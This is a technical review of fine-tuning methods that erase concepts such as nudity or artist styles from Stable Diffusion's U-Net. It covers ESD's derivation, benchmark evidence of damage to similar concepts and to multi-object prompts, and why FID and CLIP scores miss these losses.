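# Side effects of fine-tuning the denoising U-Net to erase concepts from diffusion models

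## How a diffusion model makes an image and how a concept is erased from it

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing the noise step by step. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can also produce images that their developers or others object to, such as nudity or close imitations of a living artist's style. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer generates one chosen concept, called the target concept. Researchers usually do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little longer on a new objective. They usually train the U-Net, the network inside the model that estimates the noise.

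The edited model should still generate all other concepts, called retained concepts, as it did before, but often it doesn't. A side effect is a loss of quality or accuracy on retained concepts caused by the erasure. The broader term "alteration" covers any change in the picture generated from the same prompt and random seed, whether or not the new picture is worse.

### One prompt, from text to picture

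Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. Given the prompt "a dog on a beach", the model first converts it into vectors with a text encoder, a separate network from the U-Net. The encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. The model card of a sibling version, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 3*, lists the encoder as fixed and pretrained, meaning that the developers did not change it while they trained the rest. CLIP turns any prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, according to *BK-SDM* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2023), a project to build smaller versions of Stable Diffusion.

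Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it works on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation, since most of the information in a digital image describes detail too fine for people to notice. The design uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that is trained first. One network compresses an image into a much smaller array, called the latent, and the other, the decoder, expands a latent back into an image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions. To generate the dog, the program starts by filling a grid of this size with noise, which is random numbers set by the seed.

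The U-Net receives the noisy latent, the 77 text vectors and a number for the current noise level, and it outputs an estimate of the noise in the latent. A short piece of code called the sampler removes part of the estimated noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the U-Net. After perhaps 25 or 50 steps the latent is clean, and the decoder turns it into a picture. The sequence of latents is called the trajectory. Early steps are those near the start, when the latent is mostly noise, and late steps are those near the end. With 25 steps, the U-Net accounts for about 87% of the arithmetic that Kim and colleagues counted for one image.

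### The training loss and the sampler

To train the U-Net, developers reverse the process. They take a real image, compress it to a latent $z_0$, pick a timestep $t$ at random (Stable Diffusion has 1,000 of them) and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. The U-Net gets $z_t$, the timestep and the image's caption $c$, and training reduces the squared distance between its estimate $e$ and the noise that really went in:

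$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - e(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

That is the entire objective. Nothing in it concerns whole pictures or whole trajectories; the U-Net trains on one noise level at a time.

Several samplers can turn these estimates into an image. A common one is DDIM, from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, who reported images 10 to 50 times faster than with the sampler then in use. It adds no fresh randomness along the way. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) gives its update in the usual form:

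$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;e}{\sqrt{a_t}} + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;e$$

The fraction is a guess at the finished latent, made by removing all the estimated noise at once. This guess is poor in early steps, so the sampler adds most of the noise back and moves only to the next lower noise level. It can skip many levels to save time, which is how a model trained with 1,000 timesteps can generate an image in 50 steps.

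*Variance-Reduction Guidance* (2025) collects terms to write the next latent as a fixed multiple of $z_t$ plus another fixed multiple of $e$. If fine-tuning changes the noise estimate $e$, the next latent therefore changes in exact proportion. The effect on later steps is harder to predict, because the altered latent goes through the U-Net again.

### Classifier-free guidance

Images generated this way follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed. At each step the program runs the U-Net with the prompt and again with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

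$$e = e_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(e_{\text{cond}} - e_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $e_{\text{cond}}$ is the estimate with the prompt and $e_{\text{uncond}}$ is the estimate without it. (Ho and Salimans define $w$ as one less than the value used here.) A larger $w$ makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. The U-Net needs some training on the empty prompt to give sensible results for it, so CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples in the last stage of training version 1.4.

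The usual setting is $w = 7.5$, which gives $7.5\,e_{\text{cond}} - 6.5\,e_{\text{uncond}}$. If fine-tuning shifts only the estimate with the prompt, guidance multiplies that shift by 7.5, but if it shifts both estimates by the same amount, the result shifts by just that amount. Because the formula uses $e_{\text{uncond}}$ for every prompt, a change in the model's response to the empty prompt can affect every image it makes.

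### Inside the U-Net

The U-Net is named for its shape. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8, while storing more numbers at each position. Its second half enlarges the grid again. Skip connections copy intermediate results from the first half to the matching stages of the second, so fine spatial detail does not have to pass through the smallest grid.

Most stages alternate two types of block, which Kim and colleagues describe in detail. A residual block contains two convolutions, operations that update each position from its immediate neighbours, and it also takes in the timestep. An attention block has three parts. Self-attention lets each position draw on every other position in the grid, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and cross-attention brings in the prompt. For cross-attention, Rombach and colleagues compute

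$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,h,\quad K = W_K\,\tau,\quad V = W_V\,\tau$$

where $h$ stands for the image features, $\tau$ for the text vectors and $d$ for the length of the vectors under comparison. Each position in the image has a query (a row of $Q$), and each text vector has a key and a value. A close match between the query and a key adds more of the corresponding value to that position. So the grid positions that will become the dog can take most of their text input from the vector for "dog". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that these layers sit at multiple resolutions, so the prompt affects coarse layout and finer detail alike.

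The U-Net is by far the largest part of the model. *LightFair* (2025) reports that version 1.5 has 859.5 million parameters in the U-Net and 123.1 million in the text encoder. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists versions 1.4 and 1.5 as one architecture, and Kim and colleagues also give 860 million for the U-Net in version 1.4. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) counts about 250 million parameters in the U-Net's shrinking half, 97 million in the middle and 510 million in the enlarging half.

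The U-Net takes the prompt and the timestep as inputs and uses the same 860 million weights for every combination of them. For example, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ that convert the vector for "nudity" also convert the vector for "beach". Changing a weight to suppress one concept therefore changes it for all prompts and timesteps, and whether the other outputs stay the same depends on what else the model is trained to do during fine-tuning.

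### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known erasure method of this type, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocks explicit images, but anyone with the code can switch it off. ESD was meant to remove the concept from the model's weights instead, using only the concept's name and no training images. Recent papers, such as *FlowErase-RL* (2026), still test new methods against ESD.

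They start from the distribution of images that they would like the edited model to have:

$$P_{\text{edit}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{orig}}(x)}{P_{\text{orig}}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{\text{orig}}(c\,|\,x)$ is the probability, under the original model, that the concept $c$ describes image $x$. Dividing by it makes an image rarer the more clearly it shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. By Bayes' rule $P(c\,|\,x)$ equals $P(x\,|\,c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to $x$ removes $P(c)$, which does not depend on the image, and leaves

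$$\nabla \log P_{\text{edit}}(x) = \nabla \log P_{\text{orig}}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\text{orig}}(x\,|\,c) - \nabla \log P_{\text{orig}}(x)\right]$$

A diffusion model never computes these gradients explicitly. But its noise estimate is, up to a negative factor that depends only on the noise level, an estimate of the same gradient for noisy images. So each gradient can give way to a noise estimate, and the result is the target for training:

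$$e_{\text{target}} = e_{\text{orig}}(\text{empty prompt}) - \eta\left[e_{\text{orig}}(c) - e_{\text{orig}}(\text{empty prompt})\right]$$

This is the guidance formula with $w = -\eta$, so ESD's target starts from the empty-prompt prediction and moves away from the concept instead of towards it. Gandikota and colleagues amplified the bracketed difference tenfold and decoded it, and styles and attributes of the concept were visible in the result. This gives some visual support for treating the difference as the direction of the concept.

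The derivation works better as a motivation than as a guarantee. Ho and Salimans point out that the outputs of an unconstrained neural network need not be the gradient of any probability density. The derivation also starts from a formula that describes the edited model's images in general, whereas ESD imposes the target only on the edited model's output for the prompt $c$.

One training iteration goes as follows. The program holds two copies of the model, one frozen and one to edit. It starts from random noise and runs the copy under editing, with the target concept as the prompt, part of the way down to some timestep $t$. It then gives the resulting latent to the frozen copy twice, with the concept and with the empty prompt, and combines the two answers into $e_{\text{target}}$. The copy under editing makes its own estimate for the same latent with the concept as prompt. The loss is the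 squared distance between that estimate and the target:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \lVert e_{\text{edit}}(z_t, c, t) - e_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

The U-Net then gets one small gradient update, and the cycle repeats. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates, each on a single latent, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Their ESD-x version updates only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u updates only the other layers.

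Suppose the training succeeds completely and leaves the response to the empty prompt unchanged. Given a prompt for the concept at $w = 7.5$, the unedited model would push the image towards the concept by 7.5 times the original difference. The edited model instead pushes it away by $7.5\eta$ times that difference, which is a strong push even when $\eta$ is modest.

### What the loss leaves out

$L_{\text{ESD}}$ includes no retained concepts, so two sets of weights that give the same output for "nudity" have the same loss, even if one of them ruins the output for every other prompt. The loss does not protect the empty prompt either. The frozen copy supplies the empty-prompt estimate for the target, so the edited model's own response to the empty prompt, which guidance uses in every image, can drift freely. The low learning rate, the small number of updates and the choice of layers limit the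 damage indirectly. Many later methods add a retain term, a part of the loss that penalises changes on chosen retained concepts.

Training on one prompt also changes what the model produces for others. Gandikota and colleagues applied ESD-x to five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then prompted the edited models with the tower's usual name. The original model had produced the tower in 79 of 100 images, while the edited models averaged 38. Some of this spread is necessary, because an erasure limited to the exact wording would be useless. But the loss does not distinguish a synonym from a neighbouring concept that should be kept.

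Raising $\eta$ makes the problem worse. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at $\eta = 1$, they removed 83% of the nudity cases, and a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ten everyday object classes fell by 7%. At $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta = 10$ they were 92% and 34%, so nine more percentage points of erasure came with nearly five times the loss of accuracy. *Obliviate* (2026) applies a similar negative target to autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece as a sequence. It also found that a larger $\eta$ erases more and tends to lower image quality, severely in one of its three models.

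### Concept ablation and closed-form editing

ESD pushes the model away from a concept without specifying a replacement. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) instead trains the model towards an anchor, a concept that is similar to the target or more general, so that "Grumpy Cat" produces an ordinary cat. One variant matches the model's noise estimate for the target prompt to its estimate for the anchor prompt. Another, whose loss is given in *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), applies normal diffusion training to generated pictures of ordinary cats captioned "photo of Grumpy Cat". An earlier, simpler approach maximised the training loss on the target concept while penalising changes to the weights, but it gave worse results on closely related concepts.

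Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves a least-squares problem to find new $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices for the cross-attention layers, instead of training them gradually. The new matrices map the target concept's text vectors to the keys and values of a replacement concept, and they keep the keys and values for a list of retained concepts nearly the same.

### FID and CLIP score

Papers on erasure mostly report side effects with two automatic scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception converts every image into a vector of features, and the score is the distance between the two clouds of vectors, with each cloud reduced to its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

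$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts mark real and generated images. A lower FID is better. The standard test uses 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For a sense of scale, when Kim and colleagues deleted the entire middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net without retraining, FID rose from 13.05 to 15.60, and for many prompts the pictures looked about as good as before.

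FID takes no account of the prompt, so a model that drew cats for dog prompts and dogs for cat prompts could score perfectly. FID also improves when images look more like the reference photographs, whatever the reason. In the nudity experiment, it improved from 14.50 to 13.68 at $\eta = 1$, the same setting that lowered object accuracy by 7%. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this is because COCO contains no nudity, so removing nudity made the model's images more like COCO's. FID also doesn't track human preferences very well. Podell and colleagues asked people to choose among images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, a larger successor. The two SDXL variants together won about 85% of the votes, even though SDXL had the worst FID of the three models.

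Comparing FID values from different papers is risky, and only differences within one paper's set-up mean much. Kim and colleagues measured an FID of 13.05 for the unmodified version 1.4, while Gandikota and colleagues measured 14.50. That gap is as large as the effects some erasure papers report.

The CLIP score covers part of what FID misses. CLIP converts the image and the prompt into one vector each, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors, where higher is better. But the score can barely change when a model gets worse. Gandikota and colleagues measured 0.1592 for the original model and 0.1586 for the one with nudity erased at $\eta = 3$, though object accuracy had fallen by 14%. Real photographs with their own captions scored only 0.1561, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better picture. The score probably also misses many mix-ups of attributes. SDXL once drew a penguin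 with blue gloves and a red hat when the prompt asked for red gloves and a blue hat. Podell and colleagues suspect that its CLIP-type text encoders bind words to each other poorly, and the CLIP score could easily have the same weakness because it uses such an encoder.

Neither score can show whether an image has changed, because neither compares the edited model's image with the original model's image for the same prompt and seed. Gandikota and colleagues made that comparison using LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a neural network's internal features. After they erased an artist's style, the average LPIPS distance was between 0.31 and 0.47 for images in that style, depending on the artist, and between 0.15 and 0.26 for images in styles they meant to keep.

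## Benchmark measurements of what erased models lose

FID and the CLIP score each reduce a whole model to one number. Since 2024, several research groups have built benchmarks that test separate abilities of a model before and after erasure. They have found five kinds of change:

- The model draws concepts close to the target less reliably, such as wine glasses after the erasure of "cup". Researchers prompt for these concepts and count the images that show them.
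- An attribute moves to the wrong object, so that "a wooden bench and a bird" produces a wooden bird. Researchers check one object for the attribute that belongs to the other.
- The model fails on prompts with several objects. It leaves one out, draws the wrong number or puts them in the wrong places. Test suites with fixed prompts check for each of these errors.
- Images get worse in general, with distorted bodies or less sharp detail. Measures include FID, scores from models trained on human ratings, and side-by-side judgements by people.
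- Images differ from the original model's but are no worse. This is alteration without a side effect, and researchers measure it as a distance between the two models' images.

Most benchmarks use a second model, the verifier, to determine what an image shows. The verifier is either a classifier that picks a label or a vision-language model that answers questions about the image.

### Similar concepts

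Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called SEE from 79 everyday object categories in COCO. Each prompt contains one object and may add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each model.

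The benchmark covers six methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, and the newer RECE, MACE, SPM and AdvUnlearn. RECE repeats UCE's type of edit on text vectors that still make the model generate the erased concept. MACE combines closed-form edits with small added weight matrices, and SPM inserts small adapters that block the concept. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to make it generate the concept again, and its standard form edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net.

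With CLIP as the verifier, the unedited model drew retained concepts correctly in 92% of images. After erasure, the figure was 67% with UCE, 58% with RECE, and between 53% and 55% with the other four methods. Three question-answering models gave figures within a few points of these. Accuracy fell most for concepts similar to the erased one, whether Saha and colleagues measured similarity by CLIP text vectors or by the number of attributes that differ. After they erased "cup" with four of the methods, accuracy on "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Erasing a whole category often failed. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced vehicles in at least 91% of images.

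Other benchmarks show the same pattern but much smaller losses on distant concepts. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) used the same 79 objects, along with celebrities, art styles, logos and unsafe content, and tested retained concepts similar to the erased one separately from random ones. The unedited model scored about 94% on both sets of objects. ESD scored 88% on random objects and 75% on similar ones, while UCE scored 93% and 86%.

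*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on five targets (dog, cat, horse, bear and castle), with the original model's score set to 100. ESD scored 97.0 on unrelated concepts and 80.6 on neighbours, such as donkey when the target is horse. STEREO, which searches for prompts that revive the target and trains against them, scored 70.8 on unrelated concepts and 18.0 on neighbours. No method both removed the target from more than 90% of images and scored above 80 on neighbours.

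SEE's losses may be so much larger because its average includes similar objects and 63 of every 64 prompts add attributes, which may be easier to disrupt than plain names. Its starting figure of 92% also looks too high. The same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scores 71% on a different test, whose prompts name a single object and its colour. SEE's verifiers may therefore accept images with the wrong attributes, and the link it found between similarity and damage is better supported than the absolute size of the loss. Differences like these led Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) to release a shared library, described in *eval-unlearn*, that runs twelve methods and nine metrics under the same conditions.

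In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of similarity between concepts with a benchmark called EraseBench. Its more than 100 concepts cover four groups: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with related styles, members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and things that people name together (sun and moon). They applied ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which inserts small trained erasers, and generated ten images for each of at least ten prompts per concept. For objects that look alike, CLIP accuracy fell from 85% to 83% with UCE and to between 64% and 66% with the other four methods. Accuracy on related artistic styles fell more, from 69% to 61% with UCE, 40% with ESD and 23% with Receler.

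Amara and colleagues also tried to preserve related concepts. When they erased "cat" and added tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to retain, the pictures of related animals improved but stayed below their original quality, and cats began to reappear.

Erasing a concept can damage others that are only loosely related to it. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested each erased model on the 100 dictionary words closest to the target according to CLIP, with ten images per word. When they erased the yellow cartoon character Pikachu with ESD, the share of correct images for "banana" fell from 0.8 to 0.2. With MACE, the model still drew bananas in some images but could get the colour wrong. Ten images per word is a small sample, but average accuracy on related words across all 33 targets also fell, from 59% to 26% with ESD and to 54% with UCE.

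Wang and colleagues also predicted which targets would cause the most damage when erased. They recorded activity in the U-Net's cross-attention layers and estimated how much of each target's activity overlapped with that of its neighbours. The overlap was 0.27 for castle and 0.89 for dog. After STEREO erased the target, the model scored 32 on castle's neighbours and less than 2 on dog's. Scores for the three other targets fell between these and decreased as overlap increased. Higher overlap also correlated with lower scores in tests of five more targets and four methods, though the correlation was not statistically significant for any single method.

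### Attributes on the wrong object

Saha and colleagues measured attribute leakage with prompts that name an attribute, the erased target and a retained object. For a model with benches erased, for example, they used "a wooden bench and a bird" and checked whether the bird was wooden. Measured with CLIP, the attribute leaked in 35% of images from the unedited model, 52% with UCE, 57% with RECE, and between 59% and 61% with the other four methods. Cross-attention maps showed the word "wooden" acting on the bird's part of the image instead of the bench's.

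These prompts contain the target, so some leakage may occur because the model still receives the word "wooden" but no longer draws a bench to apply it to. This can't explain all of the leakage, because RECE removed the target most often yet leaked less than SPM, which removed it less often. Size leaked more than colour or material, but that result is somewhat uncertain because it is hard for any verifier to tell from a picture whether a doughnut is "large".

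Prompts that don't mention the erased concept give cleaner evidence. In *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), Koma, Kasaei and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". With ESD, the score for matching colours to objects fell by 27% on the T2I-CompBench++ test suite, while the score for a single coloured object fell by only 6% on GenEval.

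### Prompts with several objects

Koma and colleagues compared the original model with 17 modified versions on T2I-CompBench++, and with 12 of them on GenEval. Both suites automatically check images for the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. On GenEval, ESD lowered the score for one-object prompts only slightly, from 92.5% to 90.3%, but lowered it from 35% to 24% for two-object prompts and from 28% to 21% for counting. Most benchmarks of similar concepts use one object per prompt, so they can miss much of the damage.

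On T2I-CompBench++, the average loss over all 17 versions was 41% for positions in the picture plane, 29% for colour, 10% for shape and 7% for non-spatial relations between objects. Percentages for position can mislead because the original model rarely places objects correctly. It did so in only 3.3% of GenEval's images, so ESD's 31% loss is a fall to 2.3%.

Losses varied far more between methods than between categories. EraseDiff lowered the average T2I-CompBench++ score by 84% and SalUn lowered it by 48%. SalUn's images often collapsed into repeated backgrounds such as brick walls. UCE, SPM and ACE scored within about 1% of the original model.

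Koma and colleagues see a trade-off between thorough erasure and intact composition. SPM fits that description, since it removed nudity in only 59% of test cases. ACE does not fit it well, because it removed nudity in 99.5% of cases and scored slightly above the original model on GenEval. The damage from ACE appeared in prompts closer to the erased concept. When the researchers rewrote prompts that tend to produce nudity to make them harmless ("a naked man" became "a man"), ACE's images matched the new prompts 15% less well than the original model's did. ESD's score fell 9% on the same test.

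The choice of suite matters too. AdvUnlearn lost 37% on T2I-CompBench++ and 10% on GenEval, though both suites test composition.

### Unrelated concepts and image quality

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) mainly study whether erased concepts can come back, but they also test unrelated concepts. They erased 13 concepts (ten objects and three art styles) one at a time, and after each erasure generated ten images of each of the other twelve. Classifiers recognised the right concept in 75% of images after UCE, 71% after ESD-x (the version limited to cross-attention) and 70% after ESD-u. The figure was 60% for a method that fine-tunes the model towards the target and then subtracts the weight change, 53% for STEREO, and 52% for plain gradient ascent, which raises the training loss on the target.

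Lu and colleagues give no score for the unedited model on this test. In another of their tests, the unedited model scored 78% when generating the same concepts, so UCE probably lowered the score by about 3 points, ESD by 7 or 8, and gradient ascent by about 25.

The three most damaging methods, gradient ascent, weight subtraction and STEREO, were also the hardest to undo. When the researchers searched for a new text vector that would make the model generate the target again, they succeeded in less than 7% of images after any of these three, compared with 32% after ESD-u and 71% after UCE. Ranking methods by side effects alone would therefore favour those that mostly hide the target.

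Erasing a concept can add visible flaws to images that still show the right object. Amara and colleagues scored images for such flaws using a model trained on human ratings, with higher scores meaning fewer flaws. For concepts related to "cat", the original model scored 87.7 and the UCE version 72.4, even though UCE had barely reduced CLIP accuracy on similar objects. Their examples of flaws include misplaced body parts, cropped animals and garbled lettering.

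People agreed with the automatic scores. Eleven participants each compared 50 pairs of images of retained concepts, with one image in each pair from the original model and the other from an edited model. They preferred the original model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. For UCE, the result was closer to a tie on how well the image matched its label. All the participants came from the researchers' own institution, so the comparison supports the automatic scores but doesn't measure the loss precisely.

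### Why FID barely moves

FID often fails to register these losses, as results from three of the benchmarks show.

| Source | Method | FID, before and after | Another measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | ESD | 13.2, 14.5 | Related words correct: 59%, 26% |
| Wei and colleagues | ESD | 42.9, 34.8 | Similar objects correct: 94.5%, 74.6% |
| Koma and colleagues | ESD | 17.87, 17.96 | Two-object prompts correct: 35%, 24% |
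| Koma and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 17.87, 18.48 | T2I-CompBench++ average: 0.321, 0.203 |
| Koma and colleagues | EraseDiff | 17.87, 73.11 | T2I-CompBench++ average: 0.321, 0.052 |

One reason is dilution. Suppose that erasure affects a share $p$ of the test images and shifts their average feature vector by $\delta$. The average over all generated images then moves by only $p\delta$, and the first term of FID changes by

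$$p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2p\,\delta\cdot(\mu_r-\mu_g)$$

If only 1% of COCO captions mention a neighbour of the target, $p$ is 0.01 and both parts are small, however badly the model draws that neighbour. The low proportion dilutes the covariance term in a similar way.

When the damage moves the generated images towards the real photographs, the formula's second part is negative and FID can improve. This may have happened in the tests by Wei and colleagues, who computed FID on images from their own short prompts, including prompts for the erased object. If the edited model replaced isolated objects with ordinary scenes, its images would look more like COCO's, but Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

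FID ignores the prompt, which probably explains the two-object results. Dilution doesn't explain them, because many COCO photographs contain several objects. FID does rise when the images themselves break down, as they did with EraseDiff.

### The original model as the reference

Some researchers avoid the mismatch with real photographs by comparing the edited model with the original. Moon and colleagues computed FID between the two models' images for the same COCO captions. Against real photographs, MACE had almost the same FID as the original model, 13.3 compared with 13.2. Against the original model's images, its FID was 4.6, slightly higher than ESD's 4.5. This suggests that MACE changed the images substantially without making them much less like photographs as a group.

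Such distances measure how much the images have changed, but some papers treat them as measures of damage. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) interprets a low LPIPS distance on unerased concepts as a sign that the model has kept its knowledge. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the two models' pictures of flower types and dog breeds using KID, another distance between sets of image features. A small distance is good evidence that little has changed, but a large one can occur without any loss. For example, LPIPS rises if the edited model moves a dog from the left of the beach to the right.

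These comparisons treat the original model's mistakes as correct. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets about two thirds of GenEval's two-object prompts wrong, so an edited model that repeated every error would get a perfect score in such a comparison. Edited models sometimes do better than the original. In the celebrity tests by Wei and colleagues, randomly chosen other celebrities were recognisable in 79% of the original model's images and 90% of those from the version edited with MACE.

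Erasing concepts can also make a model more biased, even when each picture looks fine. Wei and colleagues compared images for neutral prompts such as "a person" with images for prompts that specify a man or a woman. After ESD erased objects, the neutral images shifted further towards the male ones, and the bias score rose from 0.005 to 0.014. They also write that ESD amplifies ethnic bias, but its scores for ethnicity fell or stayed level in their CLIP-based results.

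### Errors by the verifiers

Verifiers make mistakes, some more than others. The CLIP classifier used by Wang and colleagues recognised 97% of labelled images of the five targets and had a false positive rate of 0.55%. The vision-language models tested by Moon and colleagues were right on 76% to 85% of images of cartoon characters and art styles.

Errors that stay constant make damage look smaller. If a verifier recognises a share $a$ of the images that show the concept and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of those that don't, then

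$$\text{measured rate} = b + (a-b)\times\text{true rate}$$

With $a = 0.83$ and $b = 0.17$, a real fall of 50 points appears as a fall of 33. But the verifier's error rates may change, because edited models produce distorted images of a kind that is rare in the verifier's training data. It could reject an ugly but recognisable donkey, or accept an animal that is half horse.

The choice of verifier can also change which method scores best. In tests by Amara and colleagues, UCE ranked first and AdvUnlearn last on similar-looking objects when CLIP was the verifier. When they used a vision-language model to check whether the named object was present, AdvUnlearn scored 83% and UCE 80%, though this check covered fewer concepts. A CLIP verifier may also miss confusions that come from Stable Diffusion's own CLIP text encoder, if both CLIP models represent two concepts as nearly the same.

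### One score, many possible causes

These benchmarks show that erasure causes damage, but they can't identify the mechanism because they score only finished images. A missing donkey could result from changed keys and values in cross-attention, a shifted response to the empty prompt, or a small early error that grew over later denoising steps. Comparing methods doesn't isolate the mechanism either, because the methods usually differ simultaneously in their loss, their strength and the weights they change.

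Damage to neighbours can also occur without fine-tuning a U-Net. Wang and colleagues tested SLD, which leaves the weights unchanged and steers each image away from the target during generation. It kept 59 on neighbours, compared with ESD's 81, but removed the target more completely. They also applied ESD to FLUX, a newer model whose denoiser is a transformer instead of a U-Net. For three targets, ESD kept between 36 and 41 on neighbours and at least 95 on unrelated concepts.

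## Theory of one denoising step: why an edit for one prompt reaches others

In benchmarks, erasing a concept does the most damage to similar concepts. Basic calculus is enough to predict much of this pattern, at least for a single call to the denoiser.

### How one update changes other outputs

Let $e(\theta, x)$ be the denoiser's output, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights and $x$ for its input: a latent, a timestep and a prompt. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$,

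$$e(\theta+\Delta\theta,\,x) \approx e(\theta,x) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix $J(x)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, with a row for each number in the output and a column for each weight. *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025) calls this formula the linear assumption, because doubling the weight change doubles the change in the output.

Suppose that fine-tuning takes one gradient step of size $s$ on the target prompt, whose input is $x_c$. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the chain rule gives $\Delta\theta = -s\,J(x_c)^T g$. The output for a retained prompt with input $x_r$ then changes by about

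$$J(x_r)\,\Delta\theta = -s\,J(x_r)\,J(x_c)^T g$$

The spillover therefore depends on the product $J(x_r)J(x_c)^T$. This product is large when both outputs respond to the same weights in similar ways, and zero if no weight affects both. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets it, the empirical neural tangent kernel, as a measure of how similar two inputs are for a given model.

Erasure depends on some of this overlap. Without it, training on "Parisian Iron Lady" would have had no effect on "Eiffel Tower". *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) points out that a lookup table can have no overlap between any of its inputs, but then it cannot generalise.

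A similar argument shows when a step must harm retained data. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, study updates that raise the loss on data to forget, and compare the gradient of that loss with the gradient of the loss on retained data. Let $q$ be the rise in the forget loss that a step must achieve, as a share of the largest rise possible for a step of that length. Their theorem implies that the retained loss must rise too, to first order, exactly when

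$$\cos(\text{forget gradient},\ \text{retain gradient}) > \sqrt{1-q^2}$$

At $q = 0.6$ the limit is a cosine of 0.8, and at $q = 0.8$ it is 0.6, so a more aggressive step makes damage harder to avoid. *UNO* (2025) measured a cosine of about 0.8 in a generative model before unlearning began. The theorem concerns the average retained loss, so individual concepts can get worse even when the average doesn't.

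If training has already minimised the retained loss, its gradient is zero and the first-order theory predicts no rise. The loss can still rise through a second-order term, which grows with the square of the weight change. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) includes both terms in its bound on the loss. That bound depends only on the length of the weight change, but two changes of equal length can have very different effects on a given prompt.

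### A cross-attention example

We can work out an example by hand for one cross-attention matrix $W$, such as $W_V$, which converts a text vector $c$ into a value $Wc$. For simplicity, we assume that each concept has a single text vector of length 1. The edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$. It should change the value of the target, whose text vector is $c_1$, by some vector $r$, so $\Delta c_1 = r$.

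Many matrices do this. The smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is $\Delta = r\,c_1^T$, because any further change would act only on directions that $c_1$ doesn't use. For a retained concept $c_0$, this edit gives

$$\Delta c_0 = r\,(c_1^T c_0) = r\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two text vectors. At a cosine of 0.8, the retained concept's value changes by 80% of $r$, and at 0.1 it changes by 10%. Gradient descent on the squared error of this one matrix ends at the same edit, since every step adds some vector times $c_1^T$.

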